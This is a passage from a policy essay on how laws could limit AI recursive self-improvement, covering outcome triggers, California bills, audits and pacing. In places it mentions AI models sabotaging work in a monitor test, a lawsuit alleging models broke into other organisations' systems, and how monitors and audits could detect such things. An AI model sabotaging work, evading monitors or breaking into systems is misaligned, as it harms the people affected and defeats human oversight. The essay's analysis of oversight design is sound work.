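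NIH's precaution was sensible because it added an outcome trigger to a rule that might otherwise have missed an unexpected result. But the trigger relied on the researchers to report such a result themselves, and years later they and NIH still disagreed about whether they had.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order applies to research that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or changing which species it infects. This wording covers unintended results as well as intended ones. It would be a harsh definition for a crime, because scientists cannot always control what their research achieves, but the main penalty under the order is losing federal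 research money for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline. In the meantime, laboratories had to work out for themselves what the order covered.

The American rules worked mostly by restricting government funding. Virologists at universities depend on federal grants, so NIH can stop an experiment by withholding money. Anthropic and OpenAI don't need research grants, so a ban on RSI would have to prohibit the research itself. That requires a clearer definition than a grant condition does.

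### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check but do not define what is illegal.

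Under this arrangement, using an unlisted chemical as a weapon still violates the convention. Chlorine is unlisted because the world uses huge amounts of it to purify water and make plastics, but Syrian forces still violated the convention when they dropped it on towns in 2014 and 2015. The lists also didn't include the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in March 2018. Its use was already illegal, although an expanded list covering such agents didn't take effect until June 2020. If the convention had banned only listed chemicals, Novichok would have been legal for those two years, and perhaps for decades before.

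One commenter on the lawyer's post proposes a similar structure for superintelligence. The United States and China would publish a long list of forbidden methods and also forbid any new method of building it. The general prohibition would cover important activities that the list missed, but it would still have to define what it forbids. The convention defines this by a purpose that few legitimate chemists share. People who make ink and people who make mustard gas may buy the same ingredient for different purposes. Every AI company openly wants to build better models, so a ban on using AI for that purpose would cover nearly all of AI companies' research.

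The part about quantities is more useful. A chemist who claims to need nerve agent for medical research can't justify having a warehouse full of it. Similarly, if a company says that its AI agents are only monitoring other models, inspectors can ask why the agents use half of the company's research computing.

By July 2023 members of the convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Enforcement against hidden programmes has been weaker. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Syria used chlorine as a weapon after joining the convention and promising to give up its chemical weapons. A good definition made it possible to say that this broke the law, but didn't prevent it.

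### Assault weapons

The US assault weapons ban of 1994 is the usual example of a list that manufacturers designed around. Congress wanted to ban military-style guns without banning hunting rifles, many of which also reload automatically after each shot. The law banned certain models by name and copies of them. It also banned any semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine and at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a conspicuous pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor (or a barrel threaded for one) and a grenade launcher.

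The 1994 US assault weapons ban listed Colt's AR-15 by name. Colt removed the bayonet mount and the flash suppressor, which left the pistol grip as the only listed feature, one short of the two that would have made the rifle illegal, and sold it as the Match Target. It fired the same ammunition just as fast. An AI company could comply with a list of forbidden research practices in the same way, by dropping whichever practices mattered least to its results.

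The law also limited new magazines to ten rounds. The commenter who made the superintelligence proposal considers this the more coherent part, because bystanders sometimes stop a gunman while he is reloading. Magazine size affects how many people he can shoot, whereas a bayonet mount hardly does. But the law let people keep and sell existing guns and magazines, and manufacturers had increased production before it took effect. The country had tens of millions of large magazines, so the limit could not have had much effect for many years, and the ban expired after ten years.

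In a 2004 assessment for the US Department of Justice, the criminologist Christopher Koper and his colleagues concluded that if Congress renewed the ban, its effects on gun violence would probably be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". The banned guns had accounted for at most about 8% of gun crimes before the ban. Better wording would have stopped the Match Target, but the ban would still not have covered the handguns used in most shootings.

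The Ban RSI campaign's exemption for today's models resembles the exemption for existing guns. A company that expected such a law would try to finish its best model before the deadline. Models are also easier to copy than rifles, since a company can run as many copies as its chips allow.

### Physical quantities and known ingredients

Arms controllers had an advantage that an AI regulator lacks, because an explosion has a true yield. The cable and the seismographs produced different estimates in Nevada in 1988, but both were of the same physical quantity, and scientists could check them by analysing the radioactive debris. AI progress has no true speed in this sense. Two indexes can differ because they measure different abilities, and more accurate tests would not settle which abilities should count under the law.

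Nuclear inspectors also know which material to look for. A country can't build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however good its engineers are, and making either takes large, specialised plants. Inspectors understand the link from material to weapon well enough to specify how much material should worry them. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling, and economists disagree about whether a shortage of it would stop recursive self-improvement. Drafters of an AI ban could therefore control the wrong input, which was never a serious risk with plutonium.

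The same commenter compares today's AI researchers to the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who saw that fission was dangerous but could not yet have written detailed rules for centrifuges. When Nixon and Brezhnev agreed on a 150-kiloton limit, their governments had been measuring nuclear explosions for decades. For RSI, outsiders have closely measured the speedup only once, at one company.

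## Combining activity rules with outcome triggers

A law can restrict particular AI research activities only after a measured speedup in progress. Companies could automate research as much as they liked while progress was slow. Once it accelerated, officials could order specific changes instead of just telling a company to slow down. A bill that California lawmakers introduced in December 2026 would create a similar system.

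### Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the bill on 7 December with Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended in November that the state gain the power to cap the development and use of RSI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office.

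The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a proposed trigger for state intervention. Developers of frontier models would publish monthly reports on how they use computing power. After a finding that AI was accelerating at a pace that could threaten security or developers' control of their systems, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require developers to devote a percentage of their computing power to reducing risks, or delay the internal use of new models.

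The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), published the day before, describes limits that would apply all the time. Companies could use only a capped share of their computing power for RSI and would have to wait before using a new model to train others. The emergency office would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

A law can impose restrictions only after someone finds a dangerous acceleration, or it can keep a permanent cap on RSI computing and raise or lower it in response to findings. With a permanent cap, a late finding does less harm because some limit already applies. But the state would have to define RSI computing from the first day, which requires difficult decisions about which experiments count.

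Capping automated research at a share of a company's computing also lets that research grow whenever the company adds chips, even if it adds them for other purposes. Under a 20% cap, a company with 300,000 chips could use 60,000 of them for automated research. If it bought another 100,000 chips to serve customers, it could use 80,000, an increase of a third. A cap set at a fixed number of chip-hours would avoid this.

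Reserving computing for risk mitigation would slow a company only slightly. Under Redwood Research's formula, taking away 20% of the computing used to improve training methods would slow those improvements by only about 10%. The power to reserve computing is worth having because it would support safety work, but an official who wanted to stop an acceleration would need one of the other powers.

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the limits "speed limits", though the provisions it reports restrict computing and waiting times rather than setting a maximum speed.

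### Who makes the finding, and by what test

According to the later account, "certain regulatory findings by lawmakers" would trigger the emergency office's powers. The phrase is odd because lawmakers don't usually make regulatory findings. It could mean that the Legislature itself must vote that AI progress has become dangerous, or that the bill lists the findings and an agency makes them.

The second arrangement would work much better. California's Legislature is normally out of session for most of the autumn, so a company that accelerated in October might face no finding until January. Legislators would also have to vote on confidential evidence about a handful of companies, several of them large employers in the state. An agency can work all year and keep the evidence confidential. The emergency office already receives reports of serious AI safety incidents under SB 53, so it is a less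 strange choice than it seems, but it would need staff who can judge AI research.

Neither account defines its test as a multiple of an old pace. The first account's wording combines an outcome, acceleration, with a forecast that it "could threaten" security or control. A company moving at three times its old pace might pass if it could monitor its models well, while one moving at 1.3 times might fail if it could not. This is sensible in principle, because the safe speed depends on the safeguards. But the test relies on forecasts, and a company's experts will forecast that everything is under control. The gain-of-function rules had the same weakness, because they relied on what researchers could reasonably anticipate.

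The law could make the forecast easier to check by comparing how long a thorough safety test of a new model takes with how often a company's researchers get a substantially better one. If the test takes eight weeks and a better model arrives every six, the researchers will always be working with a model that nobody has finished testing. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute warns more generally that speedups could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and to develop and test safeguards. A company could cheat by shortening its tests or by calling a new model a minor update, so outside evaluators would have to set the length of the tests and decide what counts as new.

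In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, the research group Forethought had earlier proposed a similar rule for companies to adopt themselves. A company would work out how fast it could safely advance, given its current safeguards, and promise not to go faster. It could break the promise if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Every AI company seems to believe it has such a competitor, so they might all use the exception, and the rule would then limit none of them. A state that limited all the leading companies at once would have less need for the exception.

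Becker says his bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but he has not named them. Identifying them would require measuring the pace at six or more laboratories, and METR needed 12 weeks to measure one. The list might also change each quarter, and a company in fifth place would gain a lot by slowing down just enough to come sixth. Coverage based on the computing used in training, as in SB 53, would be easier to apply.

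### McNerney's pause

A bill from another Bay Area Democrat, Senator Jerry McNerney, would temporarily pause the development of RSI, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls self-improving AI. As reported, the pause would not depend on any finding that AI progress had accelerated.

This avoids the delay in Becker's trigger, but what it stops then depends entirely on how it defines RSI. Newsom's recommendations describe RSI as a model being able to design its own successor without human input. A pause with that definition would stop nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI is known to do now, while a looser definition could stop ordinary coding. Becker's law could stay vague about activities until an acceleration gave officials a particular company and set of practices to examine.

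Whether a pause or a trigger is better depends on how fast the speedup would grow. If it doubled every month, as in the worst case worked out for speedup thresholds, no trigger could act in time and only a restriction already in force would help. If it doubled every year, a pause would stop a lot of harmless research to avoid a delay in responding that hardly mattered. A short pause also makes sense if the state expects to use the time, for example to calibrate the companies' tests against each other before a trigger applies. The pause would then need an end date, and preferably a list of what the state must finish by then.

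A separate McNerney measure would require outside evaluators from a system set up under an earlier law, apparently SB 813, to oversee AI development continuously. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI's risks. This measure may help Becker's trigger more than the pause would, because evaluators already inside a company wouldn't need weeks to learn how it works.

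### One case, from monthly report to order

Suppose a law with Becker's trigger is in force, and a covered company gives its researchers a new model on 1 March. Progress doubles in pace that day, and the speedup then doubles every six months. The dates below are assumptions, and most are generous.

| Step | Evidence | Finished | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company files its March report | Computing used for each kind of work | 15 April | Which experiments AI ran |
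| An evaluator checks it | Job logs and chip inventories | 6 May | Access to secret research |
| The office measures the pace | Scores of internal models | 1 July | Which index and starting date to use |
| The office makes a finding | The pace, plus tests of the company's safeguards | 15 July | Whether the pace "could threaten" control |
| The two sides discuss alternatives, and the office issues an order | The company's own plan to slow down | 14 August | Whether the plan is enough |

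The March report shows that experiments run by AI rose from 15% of research computing to 40%. The company attributes most of the increase to automated tuning. The evaluator checks the job logs and finds that agents were also rewriting the training code. The company objects that the logs contain its most valuable secrets, and the two sides take a week to agree on who may read them.

The office then takes eight weeks to measure the pace, less time than METR took, because it chose its index in advance. Its central estimate is 2, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. The company's expert starts the trend one model later and gets 1.2.

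The office next considers control. In a test where researchers told the model to sabotage its work, the company's monitors caught 70% of the attempts, down from 90% for the previous model. The company replies that this year's sabotage was harder to spot, which may well be true. The office still finds that the pace threatens control. After a month of talks about alternatives, which the bill apparently allows, it orders the company to cut AI-run experiments back to 15% of its research computing and to wait 60 days before using its next model internally.

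By then five and a half months have passed. By the formula used earlier for speedup thresholds, the company has made progress that would have taken about 15 months at the old pace, and its speedup has risen from two to almost four. If the company asks a court to suspend the order and the judge takes two months to refuse, it makes about eight more months' worth of progress.

So the combination doesn't solve the problem that an outcome-based ban takes effect late. As described, it could take effect even later, because the office has to show both a speedup and a threat to control, and then negotiate.

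A better design would use the early evidence to trigger a temporary limit. For example, if AI-run experiments more than doubled their share of research computing in a month, the law could return them to their earlier level from the day of the report until the office reached a decision. In the example, the limit would start on 15 April, after about three months' worth of progress at the old pace. There would be some false alarms, since a company that had just finished a large training run might have more chips free for experiments. But a false alarm would only slow experiments for a few months, which is far milder than a prison sentence, and the office could shorten that time by clearing the company quickly.

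This early limit would miss a model that only gave researchers advice, but the measurement of overall progress could still catch that. The two kinds of rule complement each other here because the early limit is quick but easy to fool, and the slower measurement is hard to avoid.

### Clearer orders, more discretion

The combination largely solves the problem of fair warning. A statute has to describe forbidden research for every company and for years ahead, whereas an order can bar one company from letting its agents start experiments on a certain cluster without approval. Employees can understand such an order, so it is fair to punish them for disobeying it.

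The order still depends on a guess about what drives progress, so the law should let officials change it after a new measurement without restarting the whole procedure.

In exchange, officials get a great deal of discretion. The governor appoints the head of the emergency office, and governors like having AI companies' jobs and tax revenue in the state. But a governor in political trouble might want to be seen shutting an AI company down. Bonta would also face questions about bias if his office advised on an order against OpenAI, because he sponsors the bill and sued the company in November, alleging that it lost control of experimental models that then broke into other organisations' systems.

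The law could narrow this discretion by requiring the office, if the speedup passed a stated threshold, to issue an order within 30 days or publish its reasons for not doing so. The company could then challenge the measurement, and outsiders could challenge a refusal to act. Officials would still make judgements about control, but they couldn't delay a decision just because the evidence was embarrassing.

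State law is also limited by jurisdiction, which better drafting can't fix. AI companies run computers and employ researchers outside California, and they would surely argue that a state emergency office can't regulate experiments in Texas. A court might disagree, but settling the question would take time, and the response to a trigger can't wait.

### Degrees instead of a switch

A graded scheme would add duties as AI took over more of the research, so that less would depend on any single finding. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026) proposes a scheme with five levels. The article is a July commentary from the newspaper *Economic Observer* and has no official standing in China.

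| Level | What the AI does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limit its resources and permissions, and submit to outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Get a special licence and accept continuous audits |
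| 5 | Carries out full RSI | Never develop it unsupervised, and run experiments only with top security and joint international assessment |

The commentary criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals because they would regulate models by their capabilities and catastrophic risks but leave the loop itself intact. It proposes breaking the loop with four "gates", which restrict what a system may modify, which resources it may use, whether it may judge its own work, and whether a major change can take effect without a person's approval. The third gate would stop one system from proposing an improvement, making it and then declaring it a success. A company might comply by using a second copy of the same model as the judge, so the rule should require the judge to be a person or a model with different training. Like other rules that require human approval, the fourth gate has the weakness that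 the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) noted after a two-day workshop of 20 experts.

The levels overlap. The agent in Karpathy's project had a fixed goal, which suggests level 2, but it chose its own changes to the training code, which suggests level 3. This matters less than it would under a ban, because a misclassification would lead to some unnecessary limits and tests rather than a crime. The line between levels 3 and 4 matters more. If the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads kept rising by about four percentage points a month, as it did between February and August, it would pass half in early 2027, and Anthropic would need a licence. Anthropic would also measure the share itself, using Claude's ratings.

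To reach Level 5, a system must find its weaknesses, propose a remedy, carry it out and evaluate the result independently, and the new version must then do the same with less human help. According to the commentary, no public case has got beyond partial RSI by this standard. But nobody could confirm the last condition until at least two rounds of improvement had taken place, so a regulator who waited for proof would act only after what the rule was supposed to prevent had already begun.

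The scheme has no outcome trigger. A company at level 3 could be moving at four times its old pace and still have only that level's duties. A drafter could fix this by adding a rule that moves a company up one level whenever its measured speedup passes a limit. That would be gentler than Becker's switch, and the company would know beforehand which duties came next.

In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology has worked on the same problem, starting its RSI project with an $875,000 grant. When it announced the project, it noted that there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. The project's director, Krystal Jackson, has since begun a series of posts on where to draw the line. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which system configurations call for stronger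 safeguards.

Regulating how a model is configured is a promising approach. The same model can be set up in two ways. In the first, it suggests changes to training code and an engineer decides whether to use them. In the second, it can edit the code, start training runs and replace the model it runs on. The model's capability is the same in both, but the second setup could complete a loop of self-improvement without human help. An inspector can check permissions in an afternoon instead of relying on months of test scores. But a company can change permissions in a minute, so the inspector would need a tamper-proof record of past permissions. Permissions also don't show how fast a loop runs, and a loop that includes a person could still be very fast.

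### Audits, pacing and disclosure instead of a ban

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, opposes officials setting any limits for now. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), he argues that they couldn't design good standards for a field changing so fast, and that bad ones would probably make AI development less safe. He wants private, expert organisations to verify that AI companies do what they say, with federal agencies overseeing the verifiers.

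He draws a comparison with company accounts. If the law made Walmart publish its income but auditing didn't exist, nobody could rely on the number. AI companies are in roughly that position under SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, which require them to publish safety policies but provide no way to check whether the companies follow them. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a campaign group accused the company of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body could settle the argument.

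Ball thinks the new organisations could start without a law, for example if insurers refused to cover an AI company that had not passed verification. He admits that they could become too friendly with the industry, make life harder for new companies or turn into box-checkers. (He discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.)

He is right that officials would struggle to write rules for training an AI model safely, but limiting the number of experiments that AI may run takes less expertise. His main proposal also includes no response for cases where the verifiers find that a company has been entirely honest and is accelerating dangerously. His verifiers would therefore work better as a source of evidence for a trigger like Becker's than as a replacement for it.

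Others have been debating "pacing", which usually means deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Becker used the same word in the title of his announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who hosted a two-part discussion of the idea, hasn't taken a side. But he thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses, and that slowing down could conceivably allow time for better security at biology laboratories and other precautions.

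The posts he hosted came from the Institute for Progress. In the first, Fist and Khan define pacing in two parts. First, the government would specify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for it. Then, if a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage the company to move people and computing into safety research, society's defences or spreading existing AI more widely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* later gave the details.

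IFP's full blueprint from August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, has the same structure as Becker's bill but is much softer. Crossing a threshold would "trigger consideration" of moving resources. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write the thresholds as guidelines, and its annual budget would be at least $84 million. IFP doesn't think present automation justifies using them. It also says pacing could still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today.

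Unlike a plain cap, moving computing from research to customers lets a company keep earning money from its chips, so it has less reason to fight the rule. But the revenue can buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this slower loop could accelerate by itself. A threshold that only starts a discussion also gives companies plenty of time. The case for the blueprint is that officials should plan their response before they are under pressure to do something drastic, such as banning data centres. That argument holds even for someone who would prefer a much stricter law.

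In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) welcomed the blueprint and compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake and hardly any instruments. The institute's proposals would mainly supply the instruments.

Disclosure laws would do the same. The institute supports bills in Congress that would require companies to report serious incidents involving models used only internally, one of them within 72 hours. Rep. Whitesides's office says his monitoring bill would let federal evaluators ask companies how much work AI completes without human review. These duties are light, and they don't require an exact definition of RSI, since an unnecessary report does little harm. They also fill a gap in current law. By the institute's reading, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the summer break-in by its models, although Bonta's lawsuit,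 which may rest on other laws, partly concerns how late the company disclosed it. A disclosure law can't make anyone slow down, so someone who fears an acceleration lasting only months should want the power to give orders in place before the reports start to look alarming.

### What the White House auditors could supply

Every trigger discussed here relies on data that companies produce about themselves. Anthropic could redact the evidence METR found most useful, and Salvaggio adds that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. Becker's bill would require independent evaluators to verify the monthly reports, though he says the cost is still being worked out. Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate, an AI company with $10 billion in revenue would pay up to $10 million a year, which would fund a far larger team than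 the two and a half people METR had at Anthropic.

Some auditors may be in place sooner. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

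These auditors could be most useful for routine checks. They could check that the computing a company reports accounts for all the chips it owns or rents, much as a financial auditor compares reported income with bank statements. If a company reported that 60,000 chips were doing safety research, they could sample the jobs those chips ran. They could record the day most staff first got access to each new model, which METR used to date its measurements, and confirm that the company hadn't left a strong model untested. With access to the unredacted scores, they could also repeat the company's calculation of its speedup.

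Auditors couldn't settle whether a speedup is 1.4x or 2x, because much of that uncertainty would remain even with complete and honestly reported data. Their auditing skills also wouldn't help them decide whether a new training method counts as safety research.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so the first audits may have little to compare the companies against. The standards cover only controls, so an auditor could rate a company's controls excellent even if its progress were doubling in speed every few months. Participation is also voluntary. Like financial auditors, these auditors are paid by the firms they audit, but financial auditors work under binding standards, and a regulator can punish them for signing false accounts.

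California could make these audits more useful by requiring every covered company to give the emergency office its auditors' working papers, including records of any disagreements with management. Otherwise, the auditors' contracts might forbid them to tell the state anything. In the example above, the office spent eight weeks measuring the company's pace. If auditors had already collected and checked the scores, and measuring the pace had taken two weeks, the order would have come in early July, after about ten months' worth of progress at the old pace instead of 15.
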